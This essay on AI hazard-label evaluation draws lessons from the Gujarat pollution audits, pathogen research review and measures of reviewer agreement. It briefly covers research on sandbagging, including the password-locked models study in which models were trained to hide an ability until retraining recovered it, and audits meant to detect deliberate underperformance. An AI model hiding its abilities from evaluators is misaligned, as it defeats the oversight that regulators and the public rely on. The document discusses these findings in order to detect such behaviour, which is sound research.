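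Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay. They do have some evidence about accuracy pay, because auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution when that pay began. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's, since the researchers didn't randomize which plants' auditors received accuracy pay.

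They also argue that the parts support each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Auditors known for leniency would still win clients if they were not randomly assigned, even with occasional back-checks. A government that copied only the central payment could not count on the same result.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They measured the effects for only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

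### What AI evaluation would need

Back-checks require a measurement that a second team can repeat. Two teams can test the same AI system because a saved copy of a model doesn't change, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building tools for this kind of comparison. In July 2026, it introduced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the data stay private, developers will find it harder to train a model to pass.

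But two teams can also agree because they both used the same weak method. Paying them for accuracy would then reward them for making the same mistake. A regulator would do better to compare ordinary evaluations with occasional, much more thorough ones.

The Gujarat auditors also had a fixed standard, a particle limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, so a correct reading settled whether the plant complied. AI evaluators may have to decide whether a model's help to a novice is "significant" or "meaningful", and a back-check can't show which of two reasonable answers is right. The regulator could have several evaluators classify the same evidence separately, then look closely at cases where they disagree.

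Random assignment works best when there are many auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. But few organizations can test how much a frontier model helps with biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, which would probably suit AI. However, a long assignment also gives the evaluator time to become friendly with the company.

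Finally, the regulator must be able to get a report on every developer. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. The new system did not clearly change that share.

If these conditions held, the effect on a developer's incentives could be large. Auditors in the old Gujarat system reported about 35% of the violations that the back-checks implied, compared with 86% in the new system. Suppose that evaluators of the hypothetical AI developer's model report dangers at these rates, and that their tests reveal a crossed threshold half the time. The table shows the penalty needed to deter the developer from wrongly giving its model a low label to save $100 million. As before, if caught, the developer would lose $50 million on top of the penalty.

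| | Developer chooses and pays the evaluator | Regulator chooses and pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evaluator reports the danger | 17.5% | 43% |
| Penalty needed if the developer can keep the low label | $521 million | $183 million |
| Penalty needed if the finding forces it to take the high label | $421 million | $83 million |

These rates come from smokestacks and drains, so they only illustrate the mechanism. An honest evaluator greatly reduces the necessary penalty. Making the evaluator's finding legally binding reduces it by a further $100 million, because a developer that is caught no longer keeps the money it tried to save.

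### Who tests AI models now

Several arrangements for outside evaluation already exist or have detailed designs. They differ in who controls the money, the access and the result.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How evaluators get access | Can a finding change the developer's label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements | No |
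| Private audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | The developer may pay for the two lower levels but not the higher ones | Agreement with the developer | Not directly, though customers, insurers and officials may react |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | The Commission | Legal demand, backed by fines | In effect, because the Commission can order safeguards or a withdrawal |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that agreements from 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, so CAISI has agreements with five developers.

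By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so its staff can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is an advantage over private evaluators, who may not know which details would help somebody build a weapon.

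The American agreements lead only to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", though these can be valuable. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models before release, have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But fixing a flaw usually costs a company much less than accepting a higher hazard label, so developers' willingness to fix flaws is weak evidence that they would accept a higher label.

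The British institute has also worked on the practical problem that companies don't want to expose their models and evaluators don't want to reveal their tests. With Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, it tried running evaluations inside secure hardware that keeps both private. So far they have done this only with small systems not in commercial use.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or to investigate systemic risks. It can also fine a company that refuses access. This comes closest to the remedy, but the power is meant for particular investigations, so a developer's own classification stands unless the Commission chooses to investigate.

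### The American executive order

President Trump signed an order on testing AI models on June 2, 2026, though some reports wrongly say he signed one in May. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

The reports also disagree about how long the government would have to test a model. The May draft asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) gives 30 days for the signed version, and Fortune (2026) describes a review of up to a month before public release. Under the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, however, developers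 may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners". These partners would receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the public release could come later still.

The order takes part of the classification decision away from the company. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable at cyberattacks a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can't change that threshold, and they would struggle to keep a model just below it because they can't see it. But they choose whether to submit a model, the order requires no safeguards for covered models, and it explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. It also covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or automated AI research.

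The White House finalized the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials would not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. More than a month later, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of hacking ability, but the government could publish which models it has tested and how it classified them.

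### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors. They think governments will struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. The government would set minimum standards and approve the rules of a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They base this nonprofit on the body that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

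They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor sees and how far she has to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit could detect | Rough cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system, usually for a few weeks, and limited internal information | Obvious dangers and gaps in documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Important systems, internal records and staff interviews, over months | Careless testing and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more | 2026 |
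| 3 | All models and relevant decisions, over several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including on the computing hardware | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, which matters most for hazard labels, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check whether a model was deliberately underperforming, and confirm that the tested model was the one the company had released. At level 1, the auditor would take most of the company's statements at face value. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was one of the first level 1 audits.

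Another strength of the proposal is that auditors would examine the whole company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a more dangerous one that only its staff can use, so an accurate evaluation of the public model could be misleading about the company.

The payment rules are less convincing. The proposal explicitly requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor only at level 3 and above. At lower levels, it relies on safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between companies and audit firms. These would help, but Gujarat also had sensible rules about auditors, and they failed while the plants paid the auditors. Most audits would take place at the lower levels for now, and auditors there rely most on what the company tells them.

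A common fund for level 2 audits would not be expensive. Neil Chilson, an AI policy expert whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, counted six model releases in one recent three-month period. At that rate, auditing a year's 24 releases at $1 million each would cost $24 million. The hypothetical developer would lose four times that amount from a single high label.

### When the funder judges the hazard

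In pathogen research, the reviewer's conflict of interest has often come from grants rather than audit fees. Under a policy the US health department adopted in 2017, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the project might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. A separate panel at the department reviewed only the proposals that the agency flagged, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) flagged just a handful in the years that followed.

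Funding officials don't profit personally from a low label, but a high one would delay or end a project they have already judged worth funding. They also rely on the applicant for technical information. In 2016, for example, NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance whether its plan to build hybrid coronaviruses fell under a federal funding pause. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and NIH agreed, on the condition that the group stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Emails that The Intercept obtained in 2021 show that Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, had proposed that condition.

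According to a 2023 audit by the health department's inspector general, NIH later decided that the project didn't need the department's review either, because NIH did not expect the work to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. NIH may have applied the definition correctly, but the panel meant to give a second opinion never saw the project.

The July 2026 policy takes more of the decision away from the funder by sending research that may be dangerous gain-of-function work to an independent panel. The government pays for the review, and researchers who want federal money have to supply the information, so unlike CAISI, the panel doesn't depend on voluntary cooperation. But the panel sees only the projects that the scientist or the funding agency has flagged, plus any picked by its random audits.

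Some reformers want a separate agency to oversee risky pathogen research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that the overseeing body should neither fund nor perform research. His model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress created it in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would set up an independent board with binding power over federal funding for high-risk life science research.

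Canada already largely separates regulating pathogen research from funding it. Its public health agency licenses laboratories that handle dangerous human pathogens, whoever pays for the work, while other bodies award most research grants. The separation is incomplete because the agency also runs the country's main high-containment laboratory.

An agency with no stake in research could make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. The public would blame its officials for an accident but would rarely notice a vaccine that nobody developed because the officials had refused to permit the research. Accuracy pay in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching the true pollution reading, not for reporting more pollution, and a pathogen agency similarly needs to aim for accuracy rather than caution. It could publish its reasons, let applicants appeal to a different group of experts and regularly review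 both its approvals and its refusals.

### Too few experts and too little access

AI companies pay far more than governments, and they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt whether CAISI has the resources to review every model that might arrive during a 90-day window. Regulators without enough experts tend to delegate the work to the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees perform much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight control system repeatedly pushed the nose down.

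A regulator can pay evaluators without employing them. Gujarat used private firms and attracted more than enough of them by paying a fee that covered the cost of the work. Higher fees would draw people into AI evaluation too, but training them would take years, and many would be former employees of the companies they tested, or would hope to work there later. Until there are more evaluators, a regulator should reserve its most thorough tests for models near a threshold and use quick checks for those clearly below it.

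Access is a harder problem. Public funding removes an auditor's fear of losing a fee, but an institute that needs a developer's permission to examine a model still has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, which might refuse it access to the next one.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A regulator could enforce this by reversing the burden of proof and withholding the low-hazard label from any model its evaluators couldn't examine. In the United States, that would probably require a new law.

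### Political pressure and delay

Evaluators who don't depend on developers may still depend on politicians. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, telephoned the president on the morning he was due to sign the order in May and persuaded him to postpone it. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the order's opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Axios reports that officials forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as director of CAISI.

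The pressure could also work against developers. An official could use a hazard label to punish a company that the government dislikes, or share early access to a model with favored firms. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that secret tests and government-selected partners would let officials "pick winners and losers". Random assignment would make this harder, since officials couldn't choose an evaluator to get the result they wanted. Fixed terms for an institute's leaders and published reasons for each label would also help. Using private evaluators paid from a public fund would add further protection, because a politician would have to pressure several organizations instead of one director.

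Developers object most readily to delay. A model that earned $1 billion a year would bring in about $82 million in 30 days and $247 million in 90. A delay would only postpone some of that revenue, but in a fast-moving market a competitor might take the rest.

If every model above a compute threshold must undergo the same review, developers can't avoid the delay by choosing the low label, so the delay isn't part of H, the extra cost of the high label. The pathogen policy's review applies only to scientists who say that their work might be dangerous, or whose funding agency says so. That review therefore adds to H and discourages scientists from reporting possible danger. A universal review costs more in total but doesn't penalize honesty, and evaluators could shorten the delay by starting on early versions of a model while training continues.

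Deadlines protect developers from slow reviews, but they can also weaken those reviews. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI regulator could avoid hurried approvals by letting a developer release its model when the deadline passes, provided the developer applies the high label's safeguards until the evaluators finish.

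## Can outsiders tell when a classification is too low?

An evaluator with secure pay and plenty of time may still reach a conclusion that an equally competent colleague would reject. This is a serious problem for three of the six remedies, because a regulator can't punish a wrong label, act on an insider's report of one or correct it on an evaluator's advice unless somebody can tell that it is wrong. Fixed thresholds mostly avoid the problem, and a reversed burden of proof reduces it by giving doubtful cases the high label.

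Suppose a regulator audits a quarter of all low labels, and the hypothetical AI developer would again save $100 million by using one. The table shows how large the penalty and other losses must be to deter a developer with a hazardous model from using the low label. The last column shows how much a developer with a harmless model should then expect to lose by correctly using that label.

| Audits that reject a hazardous model's low label | Audits that reject a harmless model's low label | Penalty and other losses needed | Expected loss for the harmless developer |
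|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $400 million | $0 |
| 60% | 30% | $667 million | $50 million |
| 50% | 50% | $800 million | $100 million |

The penalty still works when reviewers are moderately unreliable. The harmless developer keeps the low label, because the high one would cost it $100 million, but it bears an expected loss of $50 million despite having done nothing wrong. If reviewers do no better than chance, both developers face the same expected loss and no penalty can separate them. So it matters how often reviewers agree.

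### How far biosafety reviewers agree

The most direct evidence comes from *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). In this study, 18 experienced reviewers each assessed up to four real student projects from iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. They looked for "dual use research of concern", the official term for work whose results others could misuse to do serious harm. For each project, they read a short file, answered questions adapted from the federal guide, rated the risk from 1 to 5, and chose among eight precautions ranging from extra training to stopping the project.

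For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Two experts who had read the same file agreed on only about 60% of the precautions. The experts endorsed about 30% of the precautions on average, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The experts' risk ratings varied at least as much as those of 49 students who did the same exercise.

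Two of eight experts wanted to stop a project that would use insects to spread protective viruses among crops. The federal policy required review committees of at least five people. Greene and colleagues calculate that, if these opinions are typical, 24% of five-person committees would by chance contain nobody who wanted to stop the project. If members voted before any discussion, committees would stop the project 76% of the time if one objection were enough, and about 10% of the time if a majority had to object.

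The study probably overstates how much experts disagree in ordinary reviews. The experts worked alone and couldn't question the students, and the researchers had picked projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. None of the four projects involved an agent or type of experiment on the lists that triggered federal review at the time. But the July 2026 policy no longer limits review to listed agents, so reviewers will probably see more borderline cases like these.

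Institutions also seem to interpret the same rules differently. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed 520 people in the United States, most of them biosafety staff. When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the 2014 policy, 50 of the 407 who answered didn't know. Some may have had no reason to know, but the policy should have been one of the easier ones to apply, since it covered only 15 named agents.

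The broader 2024 policy caused more confusion. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed it. Some said they "literally don't know how to apply this", and one worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules in opposite ways. Their comments were predictions, because the government withdrew the policy before most of them had to use it.

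Vague wording can also hide whether a rule is working. The health department's 2017 framework told funding agencies to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create or involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this phrase allowed subjective and possibly inconsistent interpretations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. ASPR's *Research Reviews* shows that the department's review group examined only four projects while the framework was active. An outsider can't tell from that number alone whether very little research qualified or the agencies read the phrase narrowly.

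### The grant pauses of 2025

In the summer of 2025, several groups applied a new definition to the same federal grants and reached very different conclusions. An executive order in May had defined dangerous gain-of-function research and told agencies to suspend it. NIH (2025) gave grant holders until June 30 to search their own projects for research that met the definition, and NIH staff searched the projects too. In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects.

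Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment and evasion of detection. The group replied that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs or escapes the immune system, and that some were designed to weaken it. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

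NIH gave a different account on social media, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. NIH said managers had asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that could meet the definition. According to NIH, the staff compiled a list but then "inappropriately" removed projects they judged not to be dangerous, and Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

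Other critics thought the list had missed the most dangerous work. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the list contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who wants a separate oversight agency, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused the staff responsible for virology of failing to report them.

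The dispute was partly about authority and politics. NIH's list was provisional, since NIH paused projects that might qualify and left the final decision for later. Treatment Action Group and Ebright also had firm positions before they saw the list. Still, the institute's staff and its critics disagreed about individual grants whose full descriptions NIH already had, which suggests that the definition itself left much room for interpretation.

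More than a year later, the 40 projects were still paused. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, says that about half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some of the others puzzled scientists because those projects study antibodies and don't use a pathogen directly.

### Complaints about the 2026 definitions

The July 2026 policy was supposed to resolve such cases, but it largely kept the wording of the executive order. Several experts had told *Science* in May 2025 that this wording was vague and too broad, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted.

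Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long argued for stricter controls on risky pathogen research, so he is not a natural opponent of the policy. But he told *Science* that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as reprinted by SEJ. If he is right, a scientist could lose her funding over a low label that a different official would have accepted.

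Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, made a more basic objection. According to Huxiu, she pointed out that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. Better wording wouldn't fully solve that problem. A regulator can judge whether a prediction was reasonable when the scientist made it, but a surprising result doesn't prove the prediction was unreasonable.

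ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broadly defined categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its members' grants are at stake, but its complaint is consistent with Lipsitch's. Under a broad definition, officials have to decide where the boundary lies, and the agencies had still not published the guidance that might have told scientists how they would decide.

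### How much an AI test depends on the tester

AI evaluators can get very different results from identical copies of a model if they run a test differently. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 AI researchers and officials, describes precise and repeatable risk measurement as an open research problem. It notes that simple design choices in tests of an AI system's values can greatly change the results.

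In 2024, researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that included exploiting a common type of memory error, the buffer overflow. The best score on the buffer overflow tests was 5%. Two months later, in *Project Naptime*, Google's Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand reported a top score of 100%. They achieved this without retraining any model, by giving existing models a debugger, a way to run code and several attempts. An evaluator who read only the first result could have honestly given those models a low label for this ability.

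An outside evaluator may see more danger than the developer does. In September 2024, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "low" for autonomy. METR tested the model before release and found that small changes to the software around it substantially improved its performance. METR concluded that it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time it had. Its tests neither confirmed OpenAI's rating nor proved it wrong.

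More recent disputes are similar. The Midas Project challenged OpenAI's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and Watchorn and Frederiksen questioned Google's cybersecurity rating for Gemini 3 Pro. In both cases the critics worked from published documents and couldn't run the decisive tests. Their objections show that a classification is open to question, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence to impose a fine.

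Capability tests mostly err by underestimating a model. A model may fail a task because the tester used it badly, but if it succeeds under fair conditions, it has the ability. An outsider with better methods can therefore prove some low classifications wrong. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that retraining is one such method. The researchers trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then found that further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability without the password. A regulator that let its evaluators retrain a model, as well as question it, could catch more under-classification.

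Outside checking works best when a threshold describes something a model can do by itself, such as breaking into a particular kind of network. It is much less useful when the threshold depends on how much a model helps people or how much harm they would then do.

### The grey zone

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons is of this second kind, and the company's experience suggests that even expensive research may not settle how a model should be classified. Anthropic ran a large randomized trial and still could not show that the risk was either low or high, a position Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that he and METR had overestimated how much capability tests would reveal about risk. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a model would visibly cross a single line, early enough for companies to avoid serious danger but late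 enough to persuade governments to act.

Karnofsky doesn't give the trial's results, but another study shows how a careful trial can leave the question open. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks together represented the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

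The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. A company could accurately cite the trial as evidence that its model gives no significant help, and a regulator could just as accurately cite the top of the range as a reason for concern.

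Tests on a computer produced far more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The two studies are compatible, because a person can know what to do and still lack the manual skill to do it. But a developer could choose which study to emphasize. Newer models have also surpassed those tested in both studies, and the results of a trial that takes months may always describe the previous generation.

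Enforcement is difficult when test results are unclear, because a developer can defend either label. Anthropic chose the higher label for Claude Opus 4. If a competitor had released an equally capable model under the lower one, a regulator would have struggled to prove the competitor wrong, and insiders would have had no false statement to report. On this reading, regulators can penalize developers who lie about clear results but not those who interpret unclear results optimistically.

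### Enforcing the process

On a more hopeful reading, a regulator can enforce the steps that lead to a label even when it can't judge the label. An inspector who can't tell whether a model is dangerous can still fine its developer for a skipped test, a missing log or a classification without written reasons. In the first table's terms, reviewers would recognize nearly every such violation and accuse few innocent developers, so moderate fines would be enough.

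NIH's draft biosafety policy already relies on duties of this kind. Each institution would have to give a written assurance that it will comply, which NIH would have to approve every four years. Biosafety committees would have to use a template for their minutes, and institutions would have to report every incident in a level 3 or level 4 laboratory. In AI, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, so that readers can judge how good the tests were.

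Publishing the reasons for classifications would also help outsiders interpret a low number of reviews. In 2026 GAO recommended that the health department share key information about its pathogen risk reviews with researchers, Congress and the public. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. If it had published brief explanations of why it did or didn't review projects under the 2017 framework, outsiders could have judged whether four was a reasonable number to review.

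Following a good procedure does not guarantee good judgment, however. Greene and colleagues had the students rate each project before and after working through the federal guide's questions about possible harms and benefits, and the average rating barely changed. The students had little experience and experts might respond differently, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a longer form makes people more careful. Chemical companies in Europe submitted their required dossiers, but many were poor.

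A developer can also run every test and keep every log that its process duties require, and still read the results optimistically. A regulator could make this less likely by having disagreement between assessors trigger a review. Two assessors, one chosen by the regulator, would each classify the work and record an answer before talking to each other. If the answers differed, the case would go to an outside panel, and the high label would apply until the panel decided. The regulator would only have to recognize that the two assessors disagreed, which is easy. Greene and colleagues recommend a similar practice inside committees, where members would form a view privately and share it before discussion, so that confident or senior colleagues have less influence.

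The panel's workload would depend on how often assessors disagree. If they disagreed on half of all projects, the panel would be swamped and much harmless work would be delayed. Regulators could reduce disputes by making rules from what assessors already agree on, so that reviewers don't have to settle the same questions again. For example, more than 80% of assessments of iGEM's psilocybin project called for better security, so Greene and colleagues suggest requiring it by default for work on psychoactive compounds.

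### Measuring agreement

Nobody has published agreement rates for the classifications that matter most, such as whether a proposal is dangerous gain-of-function research or whether a frontier model has crossed a weapons threshold. A regulator could measure agreement by having two panels classify the same work without seeing each other's answers or the developer's.

In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested the consistency of peer review by sending 166 submissions to two separate committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed about 26% of them, and that more than half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Before the experiment, authors and organizers could only guess how much acceptance depended on luck.

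For pathogen research, the panels could start with the 40 paused projects, the virology grants that Ebright says NIH missed, and some proposals that are obviously safe or obviously dangerous. The iGEM study had no obvious cases, and including them would show whether reviewers disagree about everything or only about borderline work. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, plans to have a federally funded research center run the new review body and to post information about its reviews, so it could publish the agreement rates with it.

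The raw rate could be misleading. If only 5% of proposals are dangerous, two panels that labeled 5% of them dangerous at random would still agree 90.5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two panels that agreed on 95% of these proposals would have a kappa of only about 0.47. By the same rough calculation, the iGEM experts' agreement on precautions had a kappa of about 0.05.

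An AI regulator would need one more step, because evaluators can disagree about what a model can do or what its test results mean. Two teams could test the same model separately, and two panels could then each classify it twice, once from each team's results. If the teams' results differed but the panels agreed whenever they read the same results, the regulator should standardize the tests. If the panels disagreed over the same results, the regulator should rewrite the threshold, because better testing wouldn't help.

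High agreement on the obvious cases would justify fining developers for labels that nearly every reviewer considers too low, while relying on requirements about the classification process for the rest. If reviewers couldn't agree on the obvious cases, even small fines for wrong labels would be hard to defend, and regulators would do better to use simple triggers such as training compute and lists of pathogens.

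## Will a developer accept a costlier label while competitors do not?

Even if reviewers agreed on every hazard label, an AI company might refuse the correct one because a competitor with an equally dangerous model was using a cheaper one. If the company accepted the correct label and lost customers to that competitor, the public would be little safer. Supporters of the six remedies disagree about how serious this problem is. Some think a company or country can do a lot of good by acting alone, while others think only rules that bind every serious competitor will work.

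### Two developers with the same hazard

The hypothetical AI developer would lose $100 million by taking the high label, including $30 million for safeguards. Suppose that the other $70 million is all sales lost to a rival, and that both the developer (A) and the rival (B) have models that have crossed the threshold. The table shows what each company gains or loses compared with both using the low label.

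| | B takes the high label | B takes the low label |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the high label | A loses $30 million; B loses $30 million | A loses $100 million; B gains $70 million |
| A takes the low label | A gains $70 million; B loses $100 million | No change for either |

If both companies take the high label, customers have no less restricted model to switch to, so each company pays only for its safeguards. Company A loses more than three times as much if it takes the high label alone.

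However, even if B honestly took the high label, A could keep the low one, win $70 million of B's sales and save $30 million on safeguards. Each company is $100 million better off with the low label, whatever the other does. If a rule made both take the high label, neither would lose sales to the other, and each would lose the $30 million spent on safeguards.

Such a rule still needs enforcement, because each company could gain $100 million by secretly breaking it. With a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty and other losses would have to exceed $400 million, the same as before. But a conscientious company can sincerely ask for a common rule that it would refuse to adopt alone, because the common rule costs it less. If A's managers would give up to $50 million to avoid releasing a hazardous model without safeguards, they wouldn't pay $100 million to take the high label alone, but they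 would welcome a law that cost them $30 million.

### The end of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic called its scaling policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a promise to pause even if no other developer did. Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an escape clause, which became broader over time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent catastrophe. The second version let it weaken its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protection had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

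Anthropic dropped the implied promise on February 24, 2026. It argued mainly that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to strict future safeguards but allowed it to relax them if rivals didn't match them. Its current policy commits it to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic still promises to keep its level 3 protections whatever its rivals do, and to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

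Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes a stronger case against acting alone. He expects that a pause in today's political climate would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that looks likely to win the race has more credibility when it proposes a general slowdown.

He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". In the table, such a company is B when B puts no value on safeguards. It prefers that neither company has them, so it has no reason to join a voluntary agreement. Only a government could bind it.

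Karnofsky's prediction is plausible, but Anthropic never paused, so nobody has seen how rivals or officials would have reacted. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he opposes committing to one in advance because he doubts he could specify those circumstances reliably.

### What the critics wanted instead

Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but they argue that a company that believes only strong regulation can solve it should campaign for that regulation. They argue that Anthropic seems to do less of this than its own reasoning calls for. Karnofsky says that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. That explains why Anthropic doesn't want to wait for regulation, but it is a poor reason to lobby less, since a leading company's support could help make regulation more likely.

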